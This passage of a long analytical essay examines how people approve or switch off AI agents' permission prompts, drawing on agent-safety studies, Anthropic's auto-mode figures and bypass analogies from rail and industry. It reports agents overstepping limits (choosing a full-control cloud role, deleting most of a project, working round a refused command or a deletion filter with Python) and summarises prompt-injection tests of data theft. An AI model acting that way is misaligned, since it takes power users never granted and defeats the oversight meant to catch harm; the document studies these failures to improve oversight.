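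Less brain activity doesn't prove people were less careful, since anyone needs less effort to recognise a picture they have just seen. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance and colleagues, 2018) offers more practical evidence. Over a five-day working week, people's attention to repeated warnings declined, although it partly recovered overnight. In a three-week field experiment, people installed apps on their phones and saw warnings about the permissions some apps requested. They heeded the warnings less often over time, but the decline was much slower for those whose warnings changed in appearance.

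Changing a warning's appearance therefore slowed habituation, at least for three weeks. The partial recovery overnight suggests that spreading prompts out would help too. But neither remedy gives people a better reason to pay attention. If 998 prompts in 1,000 are harmless, a developer who notices every new colour can still learn that the colours mean nothing. Cutting needless prompts would address that problem more directly, and Ancker and colleagues similarly recommend reducing repeated reminders.

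### An answer that habit gets wrong

A check can sometimes still work after people start answering it out of habit, if the habitual answer is wrong when there is danger. A developer who always types `test-eu-1` will probably type it again on the day her agent connects to the live database, `prod-eu-2`. If the software compares her answer with the active connection, it can reject the answer and hold the command even if she isn't paying attention.

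A box with only the question "Is this the right system?" lacks this advantage, because she would answer "yes" on both days. A prompt that displays the name for her to copy also lacks it, so she should have to give the name before the software shows it.

After the rejection, she could still look up the correct name and type it irritably. The comparison also can't help someone who works on the live database every day, because the name she types by habit will be correct even when the command is disastrous. She would need a question whose usual answer is wrong for a dangerous command, such as how many records it will delete.

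Such a comparison is reliable only if the equipment behind it works. The Gulfstream had a mechanical backup that should have stopped the pilots from advancing the throttles more than 6 degrees while the gust lock was on. When the NTSB tested nine other G-IVs, the throttles moved three to four times that far.

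## Approving the actions of AI agents

Even a developer who reads every prompt can approve a disastrous command if the prompt leaves out what makes it dangerous. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of trouble with AI agents, gives the example of `python3 setup.py`. The command looks routine, but it runs whatever is in `setup.py`, and the user can't tell what that is without opening the file. In 31 of the reports, the prompt gave the user too little information about what the command would do.

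*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) counts 15 production systems that pause the agent to ask for permission.

### What the user would need to know

To judge a command, a user needs to know what it will change, whether anyone could undo the change, and whether the change belongs to the task. Sometimes that requires knowing what the agent did earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni et al., 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`, and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, so the user would have to know what went into the file to see that the request breaks the instruction.

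Users may also not realise how much power they are handing over. An agent acts with access rights its user lends it, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that the question "allow this action?" doesn't show which rights those are. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full control of the cloud account. The company's automated reviewer stopped it, but a person who only wanted to see some invoices might not have recognised the name of the role.

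An experiment with automated reviewers suggests how much this missing information matters. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) pairs dangerous tasks with safe twins, in which the corresponding command does no harm. Without a report of the command's effects, a reviewer blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. With the report, it blocked 1.0% of them and stopped the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks.

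These reviewers were language models, but a person who sees only the text of a command has the same difficulty. If a dangerous command and a harmless one look alike, the reader will refuse both or approve both, depending on how strict they are.

### One dangerous command in each of 1,053 sessions

The 13.6% catch rate mentioned earlier comes from a study Anthropic published in August 2026. A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were taking part in an evaluation but were not told which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. If the tester approved it, nothing dangerous ran.

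The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or about 14%. Auto mode, the automated reviewer in Claude Code, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. If testers who clicked quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts, each person's attention declined less than these figures suggest.

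Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers refused 6 that auto mode allowed. The remaining figures in the table are calculated by subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If either the person or the automated reviewer could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943. That is a catch rate of 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the automated reviewer alone.

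The testers caught 6 (5%) of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. At their overall rate, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. The commands that got past the software were probably harder for people to spot too. As with the nurses who double-checked medicines, a second checker helps less when both checkers tend to miss the same errors.

In the earlier example with 2 dangerous commands in 1,000, a person who raised the catch rate by 0.6 percentage points would save about 16 minutes of repair per 1,000 commands, but reading them all at five seconds each would take 83 minutes. If 2 in every 100 commands were dangerous, the same reading would save about 2.7 hours of repair and be worth the time.

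This assumes that the person can only add refusals. In practice, the person can often overrule the software, and Claude Code sometimes asks for the user's approval after auto mode has blocked a command. The testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that auto mode would have blocked. If users treated a blocked command like any other prompt, they would let 85% of those commands through. They would presumably look harder at a command that auto mode had just blocked, but the study didn't test this.

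### How far to trust the comparison

The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. Developers with their own database at stake might read more carefully, but they might also be more distracted because they have a deadline and have used the agent safely for months.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result because it sells Claude Code. It reports that auto mode users on its business plans complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). A modest bias could hardly explain a gap between 13.6% and 89%, but the choice of test commands could greatly affect it. Anthropic designed auto mode to recognise irreversible and destructive commands, so auto mode should do well on clearly dangerous ones.

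Auto mode did much worse on the tasks in *Shall We Approve?*, where 62.7% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm with it switched on. When the researchers replaced its reviewer with their own, which could see a command's effects, the figure fell to 6.9%. On another set of tasks, the same change reduced harm only from 14.8% to 10.0%. These researchers were also testing their own system against a rival's. The two studies are compatible if auto mode is good at catching harmful commands that look dangerous but often misses harmful commands that don't.

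The comparison also doesn't include how often either side refused harmless commands. In everyday use, people refuse about 3% of permission prompts. If the testers refused harmless commands about as often, their overall catch rate of 13.6% would show that they could tell some dangerous commands from safe ones, but their late-session rate of 5% would be barely better than refusing prompts at random.

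Simon Willison, a programmer who commented on Anthropic's published results, accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps doesn't keep them safe. But he points out that auto mode would still let 11% of the dangerous actions through. He would rather find a way to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. That would protect users even when both the software and the person wrongly approve an action, but it would also prevent an agent from repairing a live database.

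### Why users reject more plans than commands

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of requests for single actions. The company takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely. They may well, since a plan is written in ordinary language and arrives before the user has turned to something else.

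But plans may also deserve rejection more often than commands, so even someone who judged everything perfectly could reject far more of them. A user can reject a perfectly safe plan because it is too complicated or solves the wrong problem. Rejecting a plan to get changes also wastes little work, because the agent hasn't started yet. Once a user has approved a good plan, most of the commands that follow from it should be acceptable.

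A survey of 203 developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) supports this explanation. The most common reason they gave for intervening in an agent's work, cited by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was going in the wrong direction. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. People probably reject many plans because they disagree with the agent about the work, so the 39% is a poor measure of how well they detect danger.

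Reviewing a plan can still prevent some dangerous commands, because the user can rule out a deletion before the agent proposes it. But it can't reveal a danger that arises after the review, as happened in Grigorev's case.

### How developers say they decide

Developers who check an agent's code carefully may not be careful about its actions. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 105 developers said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference too small to be reliable. An action such as deleting a file may leave no trace in the code that the developer later reviews.

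Developers who inspected diffs, which show the lines that changed, were less likely to approve four kinds of action, including destructive commands and access to secret files, without close review. The habit of checking exact changes may carry over from code to commands, or careful people may check both.

In the survey, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of other developers. The survey recorded developers' awareness and their approval habits at the same time, so this difference doesn't show that warnings make people careless. Developers who approve actions carelessly may simply see more incidents.

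Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). Of those surveyed, 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). About 77% looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% did so when a request was unexpected.

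People probably overestimate how carefully they read prompts. In Anthropic's study, 86% of testers approved a clearly dangerous command, so it is hard to believe that half of all users read prompts carefully, although the testers were different people in an artificial setting.

One interviewee had stopped caring about approval requests because they were all so similar, and another approved them without much thought when in a hurry. Salerno and colleagues conclude that software shouldn't treat repeated approval as a lasting preference. If it learned from past clicks that deletions were fine, it could permanently allow them because a tired user had clicked out of habit.

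A refusal can also achieve less than the user expects. One interviewee refused several requests from an agent that was fixing a fault. The agent stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or a way round the refusal. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting people choose between refusing one action and ruling out every action with the same purpose. Otherwise, a refusal can be recorded as a caught error even though the agent later causes the same harm with a different command.

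### Rules that give the decision back to the user

Users could avoid repeated prompts by deciding in advance what an agent may do. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages.

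One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model let 8 harmless actions through and sent the user the other 10, including all 7 overreaching ones. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Design | Prompts per person | Overreaching actions blocked | Overreaching actions approved when the user was asked |
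|---|---|---|---|
| User decides every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| Model decides which to pass on | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| User sets rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

People who set their own rules had the weakest protection, mainly because they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left those decisions open. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, users approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

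It is less clear why these users approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they saw. Selection explains part of the difference, because a "never" rule removed some actions that users would have refused. But if this group had been as willing to approve as the people who decided everything, they would have approved about 99 of their 245 overreaching actions. Even if all 99 had been among the 199 that reached them as prompts, their approval rate would have been only 50%, so something else must explain the rest of the difference. Perhaps setting a rule made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, though the experiment can't show this.

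Yan added people to the third group after random assignment had ended, but the result was similar among those assigned at random.

Some of these approvals were also reasonable. Nearly everyone let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, and users may welcome a helpful extra. The cases where people contradicted themselves are more worrying. Before the task, they had said the assistant should never take certain actions, but when 56 of those actions later came up as prompts, they approved 24.

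The second group's results are a warning about automated reviewers that refer difficult cases to a person. The model referred every overreaching action to users, who still approved 46% of them. They had only ten prompts to review, so fatigue is an unlikely explanation. The prompts described each action in plain language but didn't recommend a decision.

### The same facts in a different order

If the trouble is that people can't see what a command will do, a better display should help. Hossain and colleagues tested four displays on 80 volunteers, 20 per display. Each volunteer decided whether to approve 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe.

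The first display was an ordinary prompt with a short description. The second added the exact details of the action. The third added the user's original instruction and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but picked out the relevant steps and described their combined effect, such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows". It didn't indicate whether the action broke the user's instruction.

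| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Instruction and full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, with the effect stated | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Arranging the same information better may have helped too, but the evidence is weak. After adjustment, the fourth display reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, with a 95% credible interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. For violations that depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either display.

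People also refused slightly more safe requests with each richer display, so some of the benefit may have come from people becoming more suspicious of everything. That can't explain all of it, because the refusal rate rose by 31 points for unsafe requests from the first display to the last, but by only 6 for safe ones.

If these rates applied to the example with 2 dangerous commands in 1,000, the fourth display would save about 15 hours of repair compared with the ordinary prompt. Longer reading and extra refusals would use up almost 6 of those hours. But half the requests the volunteers saw were unsafe, and each session lasted only about 20 minutes. People who almost never see an unsafe request would probably come to read even a good display less carefully.

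A clearer display can also make people overconfident. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies run at Microsoft with 12 people each. The studies used an agent that operates a web browser, and its users could read a record of its steps, called a trace.

In the first study, the agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Six people got an answer that used an estimated youth price because the agent had failed to find the actual one, and only three of them noticed. In the second study, people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's steps looked reasonable. They could follow the process without noticing that the agent had done one step badly.

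For the third study, the researchers built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the relevant parts of the trace. It made no meaningful difference to accuracy. People judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with it (77.1%) and 35 of 48 with the ordinary trace (72.9%). When they correctly identified a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the ordinary trace. But when they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new display, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6.

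The study had 12 participants, so it could have missed a real gain in accuracy, and it concerned finished answers rather than commands waiting for approval. The display may have done so little partly because its tick marks were based on the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly reported meeting a requirement, that requirement still got a green tick. Hossain's display used a separate record of what the agent had done, which seems safer, although Hossain and colleagues haven't yet tested whether people notice when such a summary is wrong.

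### Reasons for accepting an AI system's suggestion

There appears to be no published experiment in which people had to say or write a reason before approving an AI agent's action. In the closest study, *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) had students draft a proposal for analysing data and then gave each of them eight suggestions from an AI model. Four were sound, and the other four had deliberate flaws, such as invented references or an irrelevant data source.

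Students were randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 65 accepted or rejected each suggestion, while the other 64 students also had to write a short reason for each decision. Students who gave reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% in the other group. They accepted 86% of the sound suggestions, compared with 81%, but this difference may be due to chance.

This is better evidence that writing makes people think than the antibiotic trials could provide. Students had to give a reason for either choice, so the extra work did not favour rejection. They answered anonymously, so they had little reputation to protect, although they knew a class discussion would follow. The requirement reduced only bad acceptances, as one would expect if students were thinking about the suggestions and not just avoiding typing.

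The written reasons were often poor. Students accepted flawed suggestions with comments such as "worth adding" and "it's reasonable", from which a manager would learn almost nothing. Yet the group that wrote them made better decisions, so empty reasons alone don't show that asking for them is useless.

The same benefit may not extend to approval prompts. Students could find many of the flaws by reading the suggestion and thinking about their own essay, but thinking harder about `python3 setup.py` doesn't reveal what is in the file. Half of the suggestions were flawed, and each student made only eight decisions. Even then, the students who wrote reasons accepted two in five of the flawed suggestions.

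Other attempts to make people think before they accept advice have failed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three such designs did not reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

### Replacing routine prompts or preserving human oversight

Anthropic argues for letting software decide most cases, and supports this with data from real use as well as the experiment. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained an action that a model graded as seriously harmful and that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The usage data are weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, and the systems may not flag sessions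 in both modes equally well.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues for keeping people involved and designing the work around their limits. Nobody can test every sequence of actions before releasing an agent, so someone has to judge its behaviour while it runs. But the more an agent does, the less its user practises the underlying work, and the harder it becomes for the user to recognise errors. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983.

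Mitchell and colleagues also fear that if a company trains its agents on users' approvals, tired users will reward confident summaries that are easy to accept, and later agents will produce more of them. They propose adding friction when the stakes are high, for example by having users record their own view first or asking them, "what assumption does this approval rest on?" They also recommend breaks, rotation between tasks and regular practice without AI.

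One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent carries out actions that the user has to authorise. That difference is real, and the decline in the testers' performance shows that more exposure doesn't automatically bring more skill. But their position paper doesn't test whether the proposed measures would improve approvals.

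The two sides disagree less about routine prompts than they appear to. Mitchell and colleagues treat expert attention as scarce and would reserve it for decisions that need human judgement. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* similarly proposes letting low-risk reading proceed automatically while requiring fresh approval for payments, deletions, external messages and changes to permissions.

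*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for sending people fewer prompts. In its model, each request tires the reviewer a little, so asking about every action can let through more harm than asking about only some. This result comes from calculations, not a study of people, and the best number of prompts would depend on how quickly real reviewers tire.

The rates reported earlier suggest that a person's attention would be best spent on the commands an automated reviewer blocks. Suppose the reviewer blocks 89% of dangerous commands and 0.4% of acceptable ones, and 2 in every 1,000 commands are dangerous. It would block about six commands in every 1,000, and nearly two of those would be dangerous. A person who read everything it let through would see one dangerous command in about 4,500. The 89% and 0.4% figures come from different Anthropic tests, so the result is only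 a rough guide.

A two-minute check before overriding each of the six held commands would take 12 minutes per 1,000 commands. The check would be worthwhile even if it stopped only 1% of the dangerous commands that users would otherwise let through. Requiring a written reason or a second person is therefore much easier to justify for held commands than for every prompt.

But giving people a short list of suspicious actions doesn't ensure that they make good decisions, as Yan's second group shows. They might do better if the prompt explained why the software had held an action and listed what the action would change. Yan's experiment didn't include such a prompt, and the testers in Anthropic's study saw no sign that the software would have blocked the command they were shown.

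## Switching an AI safeguard off

Switching a safeguard off lets through commands that the agent hasn't proposed yet, so the risk grows for as long as it stays off. Suppose an agent issues 200 commands a day, 2 in 1,000 are dangerous, and an automated reviewer catches 89% of those. If the user switches the reviewer off for one day, there is roughly a 30% chance that it would have stopped a dangerous command. No prompt will remind her to switch it back on, and if she forgets for a month, about 11 dangerous commands will run that the reviewer would have stopped. Forgetting can therefore do far more harm than the original decision.

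### A brake released near Wootton Bassett

*Signal passed at danger on approach to Wootton Bassett Junction, Wiltshire* (2016), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), describes an incident on 7 March 2015 involving Tangmere, a steam locomotive pulling a 13-coach charter train from Bristol. The locomotive had the AWS horn that drivers must cancel and the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), which brakes a train if it passes a red signal or approaches one too fast.

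The driver had his head out of the side window because smoke and condensation blocked his view. When the horn sounded for a temporary speed limit, he took 4.1 seconds to cancel it. The system allowed only 2.7 seconds, so the brakes came on. He knew the rules required him to stop and call the signaller, but a steam train takes a long time to get moving again and he didn't want to delay other trains. He signalled to the fireman, who opened a valve near the cab floor, and the brakes released.

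The crew wanted to cancel one brake application, but neither AWS nor TPWS could apply the brakes while the valve stayed open. RAIB found that neither man fully understood that the open valve disabled TPWS. The cab displays did not show the problem, because both systems otherwise seemed to work normally.

While the two men dealt with the brakes, the driver missed a yellow signal. The warning horn sounded, but he cancelled it within half a second, thinking it was still the warning about the speed limit. TPWS then detected the train approaching the next signal, which was red, at 53 mph, above the 45 mph limit for triggering the brakes. Its command to apply the brakes had no effect. The driver braked when he saw the red light, and the train stopped about 550 metres beyond it, across a junction that another passenger train had cleared less than a minute before he passed the signal.

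RAIB calculates that, with the protection working, the train would still have overrun the signal by about 420 metres but would have stopped clear of the other train's track.

Crews had used the valve this way before. The operator, West Coast Railways, had recordings from only three earlier days on the main line, and crews had bypassed the brakes on two of those days. Nobody knows why the company had kept those recordings, so they may not be typical. Witnesses' estimates of how often this happened ranged from nearly every journey to two or three times in several years.

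Several protections around the valve had also stopped working. When a reviewer approved the valve's position during the locomotive's restoration, he noted that steam locomotives normally carried an inspector and that the valve had a wire seal. By 2015, the company no longer sent an inspector on every trip. Crews sometimes had a legitimate reason to open the valve, so a broken seal seemed normal and nobody investigated it. The recorder channel that monitored the valve had not worked for at least ten months, and the company didn't routinely check the recordings.

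Having a second person present didn't prevent the bypass either. The relevant standard kept the valve out of the driver's reach while driving, but RAIB thinks it probably didn't account for two crew members bypassing the system together.

Crews had an understandable reason to want the valve. The horn produced 90 to 95 decibels, but noise in a steam locomotive's cab could reach 91, so drivers sometimes missed the horn and set off the brakes by accident. A louder horn would have removed much of the temptation. Britain's rail regulator prosecuted the company for lacking adequate procedures, training and monitoring to prevent deliberate misuse (ORR, 2016). Seven months after the incident, another of its firemen bypassed a TPWS brake application near Doncaster to save time.

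### Battle short switches and bypass permits

Some military equipment has an official switch for bypassing protection. The US Department of Defense's *MIL-HDBK-454B*, a handbook on electronic equipment, calls it a "battleshort". The switch overrides interlocks (automatic cut-outs) in equipment that must keep running during a battle. A naval training text, *Battle Short Mode of Operation*, gives the example of a computer that would normally shut down when it overheats.

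The switch's designers have already decided that, in combat, a damaged computer is better than no computer, so the operator only has to judge whether the switch was meant for this situation. A developer who turns off an agent's prompts usually has to work out the whole trade-off alone, often in the middle of a task.

The handbook recommends a visible warning and an alarm whenever equipment has such a switch. Operators can silence the alarm, but it should reset automatically. Interlocks against catastrophic faults should stay active even in battle. For some cabinets with dangerous voltages inside, the handbook describes a maintenance bypass that ends when someone closes the door. Tangmere's valve, by contrast, gave no warning and stayed open until someone closed it. Opening it stopped the nuisance braking but also disabled the protection against passing a red signal.

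Chemical plants rely more on paperwork. Suppose a sensor shuts off the flow into a tank when the level gets too high, and a technician needs to replace it while the plant is running. A bypass permit records which sensor will be out of action and why, who authorised the work, when the bypass must end, and what will protect the tank in the meantime. That protection might be a worker who watches the level and closes the inlet by hand if necessary.

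*Temporary Instrumentation and Controls Bypass*, guidance from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, recommends locks or passwords on bypasses and, for those needed at start-up, timers that restore the protection automatically. It also recommends testing any substitute device before the bypass begins. Schneider Electric, which sells industrial safety systems, quotes similar rules in a product document. Those rules let a plant keep running with a safety device bypassed only if a hazard analysis has found that the substitute measures reduce the risk enough.

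A bypass that starts out safe can become unsafe over time. *Temporary Instrumentation and Controls Bypass*, from the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), therefore calls for a fresh evaluation when a permit lasts many hours, in case conditions have changed. A rule like that might have helped Grigorev, because running without prompts became much more dangerous once the old state file arrived.

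Filling in the form can become a habit too. AIChE warns that people under pressure to issue permits may adopt a "seems OK to proceed" mindset. It also recommends reducing the need for bypasses, for example by fitting a second sensor so that technicians can repair one while the other still works. The advice is sensible, but neither the permit guidance nor the military handbook reports how many accidents these rules prevent.

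### How many users switch the prompts off

Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had used bypass mode, which skips nearly all permission prompts, or had clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions began in bypass mode. The company published these figures in August 2026, a week before it began making auto mode the default for several plans, so the percentages may have fallen since.

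The 62% combines very different decisions. Someone who once stopped the prompts for a harmless command counts the same as someone who never sees a prompt. The 25% is a better measure of how often people remove the safeguard completely, but a few heavy users could account for many of those sessions. Some of the sessions may also have been reasonably safe. Anthropic's documentation recommends bypass mode only in isolated environments, such as a virtual machine where the agent can't damage anything important, and the 25% doesn't separate sessions run in isolation from the rest.

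Users can also switch off more than they realise. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that allowed some shell commands without a prompt. Anthropic adds that 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed a language such as Python, which is almost as broad because a Python program can delete files or run other commands. It isn't clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those with rules, but even in the second case, about a quarter of active users had a rule that allowed nearly any command.

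A developer who allows every Python command in order to avoid a prompt for one script is in a similar position to Tangmere's crew, who wanted to release one brake application. Auto mode ignores such broad rules but leaves them in the settings file, so they apply again when the user switches to another mode.

A setting can also outlast the task that prompted it. According to Anthropic, users can make a permission mode the default for every session on a machine or in a project. If a developer does this during a busy week, the agent will still start in that mode months later unless someone changes the default.

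### Why people stop reading and switch off

The study of 290 reports, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, links this behaviour to the prompts themselves. Its reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and include 158 confirmed incidents. The others describe demonstrated attacks, or weaknesses that had not yet caused known harm. The way users reviewed actions contributed to 105 of the 290. In 80, users had approved actions automatically, and some had enabled "YOLO mode", which lets an agent do anything without asking.

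The researchers conclude that too many prompts with too little information lead people to allow everything. One prompt they collected came from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, after a user asked it to replace a word in a single file. The prompt displayed a long line of code and offered the option "don't ask again for sed -i". That option would also cover many later edits, because sed -i can change text in any file the agent can write to.

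People may also switch off a safeguard because it gets in their way. Some agents run commands in a sandbox, which limits the files they can reach. When a legitimate command fails there, the agent asks to run it outside, and repeated requests lead some users to disable the sandbox completely. In another report, a user of the coding tool Cursor disabled its delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

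These reports make the explanation plausible, but they can't show how often it applies, because people rarely complain publicly when they ignore prompts and nothing goes wrong. The study also doesn't compare users who saw many prompts with similar users who saw few. A trial could do this by randomly varying the number of prompts and recording who switched the prompts off.

### Gates on the off switch

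The simplest gate is an alarming name. People can start Claude Code without permission prompts by typing `--dangerously-skip-permissions`. The name makes it hard to do this by accident, but a user who has typed it many times will probably stop noticing the word "dangerously". Bypass mode is heavily used, which suggests that the warnings don't deter everyone, but usage alone doesn't show how many people they do deter, and Anthropic has not published a comparison with a neutral name.

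NASA requires at least two independent actions before an operator can override functions in its safety-critical or mission-critical software. This should prevent accidental overrides, but an operator who has misunderstood the situation can still take both actions.

Companies can go further and lock people out of bypass mode with a setting that Anthropic lets them apply centrally. A second setting disables auto mode. A cautious administrator who uses both will leave employees with manual prompts, which caught far fewer dangerous commands than auto mode did in Anthropic's study. Blocking every way of avoiding prompts could therefore make the work less safe, but the published figures don't compare incidents at companies with and without the lock.

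Companies can also keep a few prohibitions in force when every other safeguard is off. Anthropic's documentation explains that rules denying particular actions still apply in bypass mode, like the interlocks that stay active during a battle. But such a rule may match only the text of a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* points out that if a rule blocks the usual command for deleting files, an agent can delete them with a line of Python instead. The study lists such filters as a cause in 52 reports.

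Auto mode should never approve certain actions, such as sending secret data to an outside service, but it has to recognise them first. In an earlier test, Anthropic's reviewer missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. A user who needs to carry out such an action must either run the command themselves or leave auto mode. If they leave auto mode to send one approved file, they also lose its protection for every later command until they switch back. A way to authorise only that transfer would be safer.

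Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test agents on 72 scenarios containing hidden instructions to steal data or commit fraud. Each scenario ran ten times. The attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 137 of 720 attempts (19.0%) when it had full access and no automated reviewer, and in 42 (5.8%) when it had a reviewer.

For Anthropic's own models, the mode made almost no difference. No attacks succeeded in auto mode, and an average of 0.09% succeeded in bypass mode, which is about two in 2,160 if each of the three models faced all 720 attempts. Comparisons between the companies call for caution because Anthropic sells a rival to OpenAI's product and the attackers had prepared their attacks against an older Claude model. The test also covered only hostile instructions, and an agent that resists those can still misunderstand its user and delete the wrong folder.

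Some AI providers let business customers apply to loosen the filters that block harmful text. A hospital, for instance, might need a model to discuss self-harm in detail. Someone outside the project reviews the application, but may know only what the applicant has written. The provider's refusal rate is a poor measure of how well this review works, since strict reviewers may turn away hospitals and approve a convincing fraud. Tracking how approved customers use the looser filter would provide better evidence.

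Many companies give administrators extra access rights only when they need them. An administrator types a reason, perhaps with a support request number, and gets the rights for a few hours. The antibiotic trial suggests that asking for a reason may help if colleagues can read it. But clinicians in that trial explained one prescription at a time, whereas an administrator has to explain hours of work in advance. "Fix the database" may be an honest reason at two o'clock but not help a reviewer understand a deletion at four.

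A doctor normally can't open the record of a patient she isn't treating. "Break-glass" access, named after the glass cover on a fire alarm, lets her see it immediately in an emergency if she gives a reason, and the hospital reviews the access afterwards. Leaving the review until afterwards makes sense when waiting could kill someone, and it avoids the kind of delay that the Philadelphia hard stop caused.

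The review can't undo a breach of privacy, so it works mainly as a deterrent. A hospital can easily count emergency accesses, but to learn whether the review deters curious staff, it would also have to find out which accesses were for treatment. If doctors need emergency access every day because their ordinary permissions are too narrow, reviewers will see so many harmless cases that they may miss the few breaches. An AI company should likewise reserve emergency access for cases where the safeguard itself could cause harm.

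### One request from start to finish

Suppose an engineer wants an agent to rebuild a test database, `test-eu-1`, overnight. The safeguard holds every command that deletes a table for approval, and the job will delete 312 tables. Approving the deletions at five seconds each would take 26 minutes in total, but she would have to stay up to do it. She asks to switch the safeguard off until the job is done.

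The form asks which rule she wants to suspend, and for which agent and system, rather than offering an "off" option. She chooses the rule about deleting tables and enters `test-eu-1`. As her reason, she writes that the rebuild deletes and recreates 312 tables while nobody is awake to approve them. She also makes a backup and restores one table from it to check that it works.

The request goes to the colleague responsible for the company's databases. He looks up the agent's login instead of relying on the form, and finds that it can also change the live database, `prod-eu-2`, because the job copies the layout of the tables from there. The engineer had forgotten this. The colleague gives the agent a different login that can read the live database but not change it, then approves the request, with the approval lasting until six in the morning.

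| Field | Error it mainly addresses | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | A mistake about how much the change will affect | The form names the test system but the login reaches the live one |
| Reason | A violation, if the person expects someone to read it | Any plausible sentence gets through |
| Substitute protection | Any error, by limiting the damage | Nobody has tested the backup |
| Authoriser | A mistake or a violation | The authoriser reads only the form |
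| Expiry | A lapse, such as forgetting to restore the safeguard | The person chooses a date far in the future |
| Later review | Repeated violations and shortcuts | Nobody does it, or nobody acts on it |

At six, the software automatically restores the rule. The agent has 20 tables left, so it stops at the next deletion. This is annoying, but the engineer can approve the rest that morning in less than two minutes. If stopping halfway through could damage the system, the form should include a field for a safe stopping point as well as a time.

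Later that morning, the colleague compares the log with the request. The agent deleted 295 tables overnight, three more than the rebuild plan accounts for. The extra three were temporary tables that the job itself had created. The team has made the same request four times this month, always for a test system and with a good reason. He therefore adds an exception to the safeguard for deletions on test systems that have a recent backup, as long as the agent's login can't change anything live.

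That exception may be the most useful result of the review. The engineer won't have to fill in the form next time, and her colleague will have more time for unusual requests. But the exception could become dangerous if someone later stores real customer data on a test system, so it needs its own expiry date.

### When the workaround is quicker than the form

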